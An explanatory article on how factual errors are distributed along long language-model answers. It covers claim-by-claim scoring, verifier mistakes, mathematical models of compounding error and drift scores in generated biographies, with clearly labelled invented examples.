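# Position-dependent error rates and hallucination snowballing in long generated text

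## How a long answer is checked claim by claim

A position-dependent error rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong in a given part of a text, such as its last fifth. When a language model (a program trained to continue text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) writes a long answer, this rate is often higher near the end than near the beginning. Hallucination snowballing is a narrower pattern in which a model makes a false claim and then adds more false claims to support it, including claims that the same model can identify as false when asked about them separately. A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact.

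Both patterns concern where errors fall and how they relate to one another, so studying them requires splitting the answer into small pieces and checking each one, rather than giving a single verdict on the whole. How the answer is split and checked affects every result in the field, as does how the text was generated.

### Writing one token at a time

A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and everything it has written so far:

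P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The text the model reads at each step is its context. If the fourth word of a biography is "Dutch", every later word depends on a context that contains "Dutch".

The model does not go back and delete text during this loop. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, point out that once a model has opened its answer with "Yes" or "No", that token "remains in the context", and a coherent continuation has to justify it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, describes the same step in terms of probability. Before a token is sampled, several continuations are possible, some better founded than others. Afterwards one is fixed, and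 every later step builds on it. A model can still write a correction a sentence later, as Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a limited number of cases, but the wrong sentence remains part of the model's input.

One exception is beam search, a different way of picking tokens, which keeps several partial texts at once and can drop one that began badly. Other systems revise a draft before the user sees it. Thinking models write out reasoning before their final answer, which gives them a chance to work things out, but they also produce that reasoning token by token, and it normally stays in the context while they write the answer.

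### Splitting and scoring an answer

Whole sentences turn out to be too coarse a unit. In Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, the average ChatGPT sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported information with unsupported. Their unit is therefore the atomic claim, a short statement carrying one piece of information, which a checker can judge alone. (They call it an atomic fact, though many of these "facts" are false.)

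Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the method with freely available models in *OpenFActScore*. They describe it as two steps, extracting the claims and then validating each one against a trusted source. The verifier is the person or program that carries out the second step. In the automated version, a search component fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model reads them together with the claim and the question "True or False?".

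Suppose a model, asked about a botanist invented for this example, writes:

> Ilse Verhagen was a Dutch botanist, born in Utrecht in 1893. She studied in Leiden and taught in Wageningen. In 1927 she led an expedition to Sumatra, where she collected rare ferns. She received a royal medal in 1931 and died in Haarlem.

The passage yields ten atomic claims, which the verifier compares with an equally invented encyclopedia entry.

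| | Atomic claim | Reference entry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verhagen was Dutch | agrees | supported |
| 2 | Verhagen was a botanist | agrees | supported |
| 3 | Verhagen was born in Utrecht | agrees | supported |
| 4 | Verhagen was born in 1893 | gives 1891 | unsupported |
| 5 | Verhagen studied in Leiden | agrees | supported |
| 6 | Verhagen taught in Wageningen | agrees | supported |
| 7 | Verhagen led an expedition to Sumatra in 1927 | gives Java, 1927 | unsupported |
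| 8 | Verhagen collected rare ferns on Sumatra | gives ferns from Java | unsupported |
| 9 | Verhagen received a royal medal in 1931 | agrees | supported |
| 10 | Verhagen died in Haarlem | gives no place of death | unsupported |

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Here it is 6/10, or 60% overall, with 4/5 (80%) for the first five claims and 2/5 (40%) for the last five. A single biography is weak evidence, because changing one label shifts the precision of that half by 20 percentage points. Researchers therefore average over many answers; Min and colleagues used biographies of 183 people.

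That 60% depends on how finely the answer is split into claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, and claim 7 arguably fails, because it could be split into "Verhagen led an expedition in 1927", which the entry supports, and "the expedition went to Sumatra", which it does not. The score would then be 7/11, or 64%. The 60% also depends on weighting all claims equally, so that a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. And precision ignores omissions, so the model would have scored 100% if it had stopped after claim 3.

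Min and colleagues label each claim by whether a chosen source supports it, rather than by whether it is true in an absolute sense, because sources can disagree.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In the Verhagen biography, the position-dependent error rate is 20% in the first half and 60% in the second, and the total number of errors is four. The chance that a response contains at least one error is the share of the model's responses, over many prompts, that contain one or more wrong claims, so a single biography isn't enough to measure it.

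The number of errors in an answer can rise without any change in the error rate. If a model gets one claim in ten wrong at every position, lengthening its answers from ten claims to twenty doubles the expected number of errors from one to two and makes a flawless answer less likely. The position-dependent error rate and average precision stay the same. Almost any imperfect writer makes more errors in longer answers, so a higher error count is not evidence that accuracy declines as an answer goes on.

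Averaging the error rate over a whole response hides any decline in accuracy along the way. Chakrabarti reports the starting error rate, the relative rise by the end and the response average separately. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, the estimated error rate was 21% at the start and about 42% at the end, a relative rise of 97%. The average over the response was 35%. The relative rise can also mislead, because a model that starts with a very low error rate can double it and still be accurate.

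### Late errors, snowballed errors and unfaithful claims

An error late in an answer can be unrelated to earlier mistakes. If Verhagen died in Delft, claim 10 is an error of this kind. Claim 8 seems to stem from an earlier mistake, because it reuses the false destination from claim 7.

That dependence alone does not make claim 8 a snowballed error. The model must also be able to recognise the claim as false, which can be tested by asking a verification question in a fresh session, where the earlier text cannot influence the reply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 stating that 9677 is not prime and then offering the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When they asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 answered no. For claim 8, the verification question would be whether Verhagen collected ferns on Sumatra. If the model answers "no", claim 8 is a snowballed error.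 If it answers "yes", it may have the wrong information about her and might have written claim 8 whatever came before it.

Factual precision also differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which the document or image given to the model supports the text. If a user asks for a summary of an obituary that omits Verhagen's birthplace, the claim "born in Utrecht" is true but unfaithful. If the obituary wrongly gives Rotterdam as the birthplace, a summary that repeats this is faithful but contains a false claim.

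Studies of summaries measure faithfulness in much the same way. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) split each summary into atomic claims and used a program to score how strongly each part of the source document implies each claim. They kept the highest score for each claim, averaged these scores, and compared the last fifth of the summary with the mean of the first four fifths. Because the scores are graded, a faithfulness of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the claims passed.

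### What a falling curve leaves open

If precision falls from the first fifth of an answer to the last, there are three rival explanations, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, set against one another:

- Error propagation: an earlier error raises the chance that later claims are wrong.
- Long context: the growing amount of preceding text makes accurate writing harder, whether or not that text contains errors.
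- Facts exhaustion: the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has only less certain details left as the answer goes on.

All of these explanations predict that precision falls later in the text. The second half of the Verhagen biography comes after an error (the birth year), follows more text, and covers facts that fewer books would mention. Position, accumulated text and obscurity increase together in almost any naturally written biography. Min and colleagues found lower precision later in biographies. They suggested both that early facts such as nationality are more common in the training data and that errors propagate, but their curve could not separate the two effects.

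Clusters of errors also do little to show which explanation is right. A passage about an obscure expedition contains several hard claims in a row, and a model can get all of them wrong without any one error causing the next. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others fixed, for instance by planting an error in the opening sentence, or by lengthening the preceding text while scoring a section of fixed topic and length. Zhao and colleagues ran tests of this kind and favoured facts exhaustion. Several explanations can be true at once, and their importance may differ between models and tasks.

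Errors do not always become more common later in an answer. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) saw no systematic late rise in errors in a small Llama model's answers, though most of their usable data came from answers of twelve claims or fewer.

### When the verifier is wrong

A fourth possibility is that checking errors explain part of the decline. Verifiers make many mistakes, and the simplest come from a missing source. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is correct, but it appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's, so a verifier that reads only Flaherty's page marks it unsupported.

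Splitting a text into claims can remove the context needed to check them. One claim from the same biography may read "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film. Vazhentsev and colleagues removed 21% of the claims in their collection because they were vague in this way, including "He rose to international fame". Replacing a pronoun with a name is sometimes not enough. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, who must be identified as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" before a checker can be sure of having the right person. *VERISCORE* (2024) addresses the problem during extraction. The extraction model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after, fills in the missing references, and skips opinions and advice.

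A fact-checking system can find the evidence for a claim and still label it wrongly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) looked at 34 claims that their system had labelled "not enough information" although the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judging model abstained on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it reached a definite verdict that the system's consistency rules then overturned.

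Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic methods with the majority vote of three human annotators on 786 claims. The original FActScore method agreed with the annotators on 70% of claims. A method that searches Google for every claim agreed on 84%, and Zhao and colleagues' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and Google second, agreed on 89%. Even this method disagreed with the annotators on about one claim in ten, which is a large margin when the model being tested is wrong that often or less. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, one verifier flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0% of the same claims.

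Comparisons between models are more stable than their absolute scores. Lage and Ostermann list scores for ten models under three set-ups, which use different models to extract and check the claims. GPT-4's biographies score 73%, 60% or 50% depending on the set-up, but the ranking of the ten models hardly changes.

Measurements of position-dependent error rates can mislead if the verifier's own error rate changes over the text. If the verifier wrongly rejects the same share of true claims everywhere, measured precision is too low throughout and its curve is somewhat flatter than it should be, but a constant precision still appears constant. If it wrongly rejects a larger share towards the end, measured precision can fall even when true precision doesn't. For example, if the true error rate is 10% throughout and the verifier catches every false claim but also rejects 5% of true claims at the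 start and 20% at the end, the measured error rate rises from 14.5% to 28%.

Late claims tend to be obscure, and obscure claims are hard to verify, so a checker may count some of them as errors when it only lacks evidence. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, following links outward from one starting subject. They sorted claims into supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. The share with insufficient evidence was 4% one link from the start, in a sample of only ten articles, and 43% six links out. The share that the sources refuted never exceeded 2%. A verifier that could only label claims as supported or unsupported would have counted nearly all of that increase as error. This result concerns obscure subjects, and applying it to the late parts of a single answer is an inference.

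However, an unverifiable claim may still be false, since a made-up detail about a little-known person is the sort of claim that no source covers. Claim 10 in the Verhagen biography is unverifiable because the reference entry gives no place of death. If she did die in Haarlem, precision in the second half is 60% instead of 40%, and the gap between the two halves shrinks from 40 points to 20.

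## Mathematical models of how errors add up with length

### Constant, rising and clustered errors

In the simplest model, every atomic claim has the same chance p of being wrong, whatever came before it. An answer of n claims contains np errors on average and has no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and n = 50, the error rate is 2% at every position, the expected number of errors is one, and the chance of an error-free answer is 36%.

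Now let the rate climb in a straight line, so that claim i is wrong with probability a + bi. The expected number of errors becomes

na + b · n(n + 1)/2

and the second term grows with the square of the length. Take a = 1% and b = 0.04 percentage points per claim. The rate is about 1% at the start, 3% at claim 50 and 5% at claim 100. An answer of 50 claims contains about one error, just as in the constant model, but an answer of 100 claims contains about three, and one of 200 claims about ten.

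Both models treat claims as independent, so an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Suppose instead that errors cluster, and a claim right after an error has a 30% chance of being wrong. To keep the average error rate at 2%, the chance of an error after a correct claim must be 1.43%, because 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.0143 = 0.02. The chance that all 50 claims are correct is then 0.98 × 0.9857⁴⁹, or about 48%.

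| Model | Expected errors, 50 claims | Chance of none, 50 claims | Expected errors, 100 claims | Chance of none, 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2% | 1.0 | 36% | 2.0 | 13% |
| Rising from 1% | 1.0 | 36% | 3.0 | 5% |
| Clustered, 2% average | 1.0 | 48% | 2.0 | 24% |

The share of flawed responses can thus fall while the average error rate per claim stays the same, because clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer responses.

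Errors that cluster only because some subjects are harder have the same effect. If 90% of answers concern easy subjects with a 1% error rate and 10% concern hard subjects with an 11% rate, the average is again 2%, and 54% of the 50-claim answers are error-free. (A later section covers measured clustering of false claims.)

In the clustered model, if the first claim has a 1.43% chance of being wrong, the error rate reaches 1.99% by the fourth claim and then hardly changes. An error that affects only the next claim therefore cannot explain a rate that keeps rising over fifty claims. Such a rise requires that the effects of errors last and add up, or that something else changes with position.

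### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the constant model to argue that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed". In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) represented all possible token sequences as a tree containing a much smaller tree of correct answers. If each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. On his slide, he described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he said again in September 2025 that these models are doomed.

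The formula is severe because answers contain many tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out that the chance of a correct output halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. The algebra is sound, so the dispute is over the premises:

- Errors at different tokens are independent.
- The error probability e is the same at every position.
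- Every token counts equally, so any slip makes the answer incorrect.
- A model that has left the tree of correct answers never returns.

LeCun himself, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, called independence "a very strong assumption". Yet the argument needs it less than this suggests. Write hᵢ for the chance that token i is wrong when every token before it is right. Then, without any assumption about independence,

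P(no error in n tokens) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

As long as hᵢ stays above some fixed positive level, this product shrinks at least exponentially. Errors in the clustered model are not independent, but the share of flawless outputs still falls exponentially, by 1.43% per claim instead of 2%. Long outputs are likely to be flawless only if hᵢ falls towards zero as the text grows. If hᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i, the chance of a flawless output declines as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If hᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², that chance levels off above zero.

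The assumption that the error rate is constant therefore matters more, and the rate could either fall or rise. More context may make the next token easier to predict, which would lower hᵢ. In long factual answers, the evidence so far suggests that hᵢ rises. Chakrabarti's estimate for Qwen3-8B roughly doubled over the response. If the rate rises and e comes from short answers, LeCun's formula overestimates the chance that a long answer is correct.

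The premise that a model cannot recover from an error drew the quickest objection. In the comments under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed to "inner monologue", the practice of having a model write out its reasoning. A model can write down a wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving its answer. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which is impossible under (1 − e)ⁿ.

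Miranda proposes a model with recovery. The system is either on track or off track, and at each step it has some chance of going wrong and some chance of getting back. Over a long output, the share of time on track settles at

recovery chance / (error chance + recovery chance)

If a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and a 10% chance of recovering, its chance of being on track settles at about 91%, however long the output. Miranda has in mind systems that pair a language model with a strict checker, such as the proof checker for the formal language Lean, so that the system can go back and try again when the checker rejects a step. His post describes the comparison to run but has no results yet.

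The clustered model above is a chain of this type, with a 1.43% chance of going wrong and a 70% chance of recovering. Its claims are 98% correct at any length, but the chance that a text contains no error falls exponentially with length. Much of the disagreement with LeCun therefore depends on what counts as success. For a mathematics problem, only the final result matters, so a corrected slip does no harm. In a biography, a false date in the second sentence is still a false claim even if the model corrects it in the fifth, unless the system removes it before the reader sees the text.

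### Key tokens and the two-rate formula

The premise of equal weight is the target of Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They divide tokens into key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding words largely determine. A name or a date is a key token, while the "in" of "born in Utrecht" is not. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

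P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, which leaves k in charge of the result.

For an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens, an e_key of 1% and an e_non of zero, the formula gives a 40% chance of a correct answer. If all 1,000 tokens carried the 1% risk, the chance would be 0.004%. The chance at 4,000 tokens depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with length. It drops to 3% if k grows in proportion to length, to 16% if k grows with the square root of length, and to 34% if k grows with the logarithm. If k has already reached a ceiling of 90, the chance stays at 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that k grows more slowly than length, on the grounds that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions.

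Arbuzov and colleagues take the share of key tokens from a measurement by Fang and colleagues (2024), who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend substantially on distant context. But if that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is still exponential, only slower. To support a ceiling on k, they rely on a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with less than 1.5% loss of accuracy. That result concerns how much of a text a model must keep in view, not how many facts it must get right while writing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark, and that their decay curves are "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves".

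The ceiling looks doubtful for factual answers. In a biography, for example, each new sentence adds names, dates and places, so the number of key tokens should grow roughly with the number of claims. The two-rate formula then reduces to the constant model from the opening example, with length measured in claims instead of tokens.

### Exposure bias

Error rates may rise with length because of how language models are trained. In the first and largest stage of training, a model predicts each next token of a text that people wrote. Even if it guesses wrong, the context for its next prediction is still the human text. This method is called teacher forcing. When the finished model writes an answer, its context contains its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and Arbuzov and colleagues credit Bengio and colleagues (2015) with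 formalising it.

Suppose a model is trained on a biography of an invented botanist, Ilse Verhagen, who was born in 1891. During training, it predicts where she studied from text that gives the correct birth year. When it later writes its own biography of her, it might give the year as 1893 and then predict where she studied from text containing that error. One wrong year may do no harm, but if the training texts rarely contained such errors, the model has had little training in continuing from them.

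A commenter on the LessWrong post argued mathematically that any steady difference between a model's next-token probabilities and those of human writing adds up, so that long generated texts become exponentially less probable as samples of human writing. The model then has to continue from contexts unlike those it learned from. Another commenter replied that an improbable text can still be sensible if each step follows well from the text before it. The first commenter largely accepted this and dropped the word "doomed", but still predicted that models should recover well from slips that people often make and correct in public, such as grammatical ones, and less well where the training data contain few examples of recovery.

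Exposure bias is a reason to expect error propagation, but it doesn't show that propagation occurs. Models also get practice with their own text in later training stages, where they write answers and receive scores for them. The self-conditioning experiments in a later section test for error propagation directly by planting errors in a model's context.

### The horizon formula

The constant model can also support an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task can become before the chance of completing it without error drops to a chosen level s. Here p stands for the accuracy per step, not the error rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, then H steps in a row succeed with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

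H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the task length H that gives a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, H is about 693 steps. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

For this calculation only, Sinha and colleagues adopt LeCun's assumptions that errors are independent, that accuracy per step is constant and that models don't correct themselves. Their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked for a running total, one word per turn, without written reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. At a constant 99% per turn, accuracy on the running total would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, but even the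 best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns declined. The formula therefore overestimates the horizon when p is measured on the first step.

Thinking models completed many more steps. In the same paper, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 in a single turn. By the formula, a model needs 99.97% accuracy on each step to have a 50% chance of completing that many without an error.

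### Repetitive tasks and the accuracy cliff

Tasks that repeat one simple operation and have exactly one right answer allow a cleaner test of the constant model. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used three such tasks: replacing each letter of a string with the next in the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that combine position by position under fixed rules. They ran models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 without calculators or code, usually on 100 problems at each length N, and counted the fully correct answers.

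With independent errors at a constant rate, the logarithm of that share would fall in a straight line. On all 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task, it fell faster. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed around a characteristic length. Hou and colleagues fitted the formula

share correct = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

in which β₀ is the basic error rate per step and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each unit of length. With α = 1 the formula describes ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which looks close to 1 but has large effects. For an illustrative β₀ of 0.001 and α of 1.01, the share of correct answers is 92% at length 50, 77% at 100, 23% at 200 and 0.3% at 300. With α = 1 it would still be 74% at length 300.

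The length at which half the answers were correct ranged from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. GPT-5 reached 167 letters with a thirteen-letter alphabet. These lengths hardly depend on the choice of formula. No single formula fit all 19 curves best; a stretched exponential, exp(−(N/N₀)^γ), fit best on 14 and the formula above on only three.

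Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. The curves are consistent with this but do not prove it, because a longer string also gives the model more input to keep track of, and independent errors at a rate that depends on N would produce the same collapse. Clustering of errors alone would not, since it makes flawless answers more common. The experiment scores whole answers, so it does not show where in them the errors occur. Hou and colleagues do not commit to a mechanism.

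Splitting a Pauli multiplication into shorter pieces helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. The half-way length rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and to 155 with three. If each step had the same, independent chance of error, splitting would have gained nothing, because the same number of steps would carry the same total risk.

### A model of accumulating error in transformers

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism for errors based on attention. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to weigh earlier tokens when computing the next one. In a long string of similar digits, only a few tokens matter at each step, but attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the difference between the network and an error-free one grows with the task length c, and that the network outputs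 a wrong token once this difference passes a threshold.

They treat this difference as a random vector with q components, each following a bell curve whose variance grows with c². The accuracy is the chance that the vector stays below the threshold throughout:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. Together they give the probability that the squares of q random errors add up to less than a limit. The parameter r measures noise per token, and q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. As c grows, the predicted accuracy stays near 100% at first, then drops steeply. It is down to about 60% when c reaches 1/√r, which serves as a characteristic length for the tasks below.

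| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash: r | q | 1/√r | Gemini 2.5 Pro: r | q | 1/√r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 0.000267 | 4.2 | 61 | 0.000050 | 1.8 | 141 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.000261 | 3.2 | 62 | 0.000075 | 3.0 | 115 |
| Multiplication | 0.0220 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.0079 | 4.8 | 11 |

The formula fitted most of the data from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, accuracy collapsed even though the prompt spelled out the rule for every move. This suggests slips in execution rather than a failure to find the method. A change of prompt gave some support for the attention mechanism. When Flash rewrote the multiplication in terms of polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place value, r fell from 0.0220 to 0.0038, and Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt.

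The formula failed completely on plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches between methods at different lengths, and the formula did fit once they prescribed a method. Far beyond the cliff, their formula predicts a power-law decline in accuracy, whereas that of Hou and colleagues predicts an ever faster one. Accuracy there is so low that telling the two apart would take a very large number of trials.

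Results from these tasks carry over only partly to recalling facts. In a replacement task, each letter is about as easy as the last, and the model is given the rule and the input. The decline therefore can't come from running out of facts, so the tasks can show that length alone can lower accuracy. In a biography, the model has to supply the facts from memory, some of them much better known than others, and it chooses which to include. It can leave out a doubtful date or stop early, whereas a model adding two 300-digit numbers has to produce every digit. The fitted values of α, r and q describe slips in carrying out a known procedure and can't be used to predict how often a model will misremember a fact, such as where someone died.

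## Where errors fall in answers written from memory

Errors in recalled facts are harder to study than errors in letter replacement or addition, because no program can compute the right answer. Most researchers locating these errors have therefore used biographies, which consist largely of specific statements that a checker can compare with Wikipedia. But biographies tend to open with the facts that are easiest to get right, which complicates nearly every result below.

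### Human-checked biographies from 2023

Min and colleagues asked three systems to write biographies of the same 183 people, drawn evenly from five levels of fame and four regions of the world. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with a web search. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled the atomic claims in 505 biographies against Wikipedia. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

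Min and colleagues measured the factual precision of biographies written by three systems. Overall precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. When they divided the biographies into fifths, precision was significantly lower in the later parts for all three systems.

Their data give some support to one of their proposed causes, that early facts occur more often in the training data. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure, so precision depends heavily on how often a subject appears in the training data. However, this compares different people, not early and late facts about one person.

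The other cause, error propagation, enters the curve partly through the labelling rules. Fact-checkers could label a claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant", and they chose "irrelevant" when the claim depended on an earlier one that was false. For example, one system wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain television series, which Wikipedia did not support. Its claim that the series is a TV show was then labelled irrelevant, although it contains no error of its own. Irrelevant claims lower precision just as false ones do. They made up about 14% of InstructGPT's claims and 10% of ChatGPT's, and most of them depended on an earlier false claim. A dependent claim usually comes after the claim it depends on, so the rule shifts measured errors towards the end of the answer.

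Gaps in Wikipedia seem to have mattered less. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence of 30 unsupported claims ChatGPT had made about obscure people, and found support for three.

### The drift score

Average accuracy could fall because every biography declines gradually or because some decline suddenly. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured how cleanly a text divides into a mostly correct beginning and a mostly incorrect remainder, a pattern they call semantic drift. They mainly studied Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023. The model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automated version of FActScore labelled the claims.

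For a text of N claims, the drift score is

score = max over k of ½ × (share supported among the first k claims + share unsupported among the other N − k)

The drift point is the k that gives the highest value. A score of 1 means every correct claim comes before every incorrect one. Another setting, m, is the minimum number of claims on each side of the split.

Of the ten claims in the biography of the invented botanist Ilse Verhagen, numbers 4, 7, 8 and 10 were unsupported. Four of the nine possible splits give the following results.

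| Split after claim | Supported before it | Unsupported after it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/3 | 4/7 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 0.792 |
| 9 | 6/9 | 1/1 | 0.833 |

With m = 1, the score is 0.833 and the drift point comes after claim 9, entirely because the last claim is wrong. With m = 2, that split is no longer allowed, so the score drops to 0.792 and the drift point moves to claim 6.

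Spataru and colleagues found similar averages for every model they tried.

| Model | Claims per biography | Factual precision | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35 | 35% | 0.763 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33 | 39% | 0.768 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44 | 45% | 0.781 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 51 | 42% | 0.771 |
| Falcon 7B | 42 | 25% | 0.768 |
| Falcon 40B | 49 | 26% | 0.774 |
| InstructGPT | 58 | 38% | 0.772 |
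| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 46% | 0.795 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 54% | 0.781 |

GPT-4's precision is more than twice that of Falcon 7B, yet their drift scores differ by little more than 0.01. Either drift is similar in good and bad models, or the score is not very sensitive to it.

In Llama 2 70B the turn often came early. For 37% of the biographies, the drift point lay in the first tenth of the claims. After Spataru and colleagues had set aside the biographies that were entirely right or entirely wrong, the rest averaged 47 claims, so a tenth is fewer than five claims, about as many as one opening sentence contains. Fewer than 7% of these biographies had ten correct claims before the first error. (Cutting each text at its drift point would raise precision considerably, and a later section covers attempts to do this in practice.)

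Spataru and colleagues found at least three kinds of drift in the biographies with high drift scores. In some, the model got stuck in a loop. After stating that Queen Suthida of Thailand is a former flight attendant, it repeated the sentence to call her a former actress, model, Miss Universe and Miss World. In others, it gave a few generic facts, such as an occupation, and invented the rest. In the third kind, a long and largely accurate biography ended with details borrowed from someone close to the subject. For example, the model wrote that the actor Matthew Perry belonged to a fraternity, in wording that appears on his father's Wikipedia page. The looping looks like an effect of the model's own preceding text, while the invention in the second kind looks more like a lack of knowledge, but the drift score does not distinguish between them.

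The pattern also varied with fame. Scores for very famous people formed a single cluster around the average, while scores for obscure people tended to split into a high and a low group. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model either produced a few correct facts and then drifted into errors, or had only vague information about the person and mixed right and wrong claims from the start.

### How high a random order scores

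0.5 is the wrong baseline for the average drift score of about 0.78. It would be the expected score for claims in random order if k were fixed in advance, because the share of supported claims would be the same on both sides of the split on average. But the drift score uses whichever k gives the highest value for each text, so chance differences between the two sides raise the expected score above 0.5 even when the order is random.

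A small example shows the size of this effect. Two right and two wrong claims can be arranged in six orders. With m = 1, right-right-wrong-wrong scores 1, three other orders score 0.83, one scores 0.5, and wrong-wrong-right-right scores 0.17. The average over all six is 0.69.

In longer texts, chance affects most splits less, but those near the start or end remain a problem. If a biography has the averages for Llama 2 70B, 44 claims and 45% precision, its first claim is correct, and the remaining right and wrong claims are scattered at random, then splitting after the first claim gives ½ × (1 + 0.57), or 0.78. Spataru and colleagues report the same average. If m is 3, three correct opening claims have the same effect. An average of 0.78 is therefore compatible with an accurate first sentence followed by no further decline.

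Edge effects also weaken the finding about early drift points. In a text with more wrong claims than correct ones, a correct first claim raises the score to about 0.78, while a wrong last claim raises it only to about 0.72, so chance alone makes a split near the start more likely. But when Spataru and colleagues repeated the analysis with values of m up to 5, the peak in the first tenth remained.

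They used a permutation test to check for lucky splits. For each biography that scored at least 0.75 (about 40% of the total), they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version scored as high as the original. They report the average probability of this as below 0.02 in the main text but below 0.02% in the appendix, which is a hundred times smaller.

The test corrects the baseline by also giving every shuffled version its best split. Even the larger figure is hard to explain by chance, because if the order of claims were random in all the biographies, the highest-scoring 40% would have an average probability of roughly 0.2. So correct claims do tend to come first in a large minority of Llama 2 70B's biographies.

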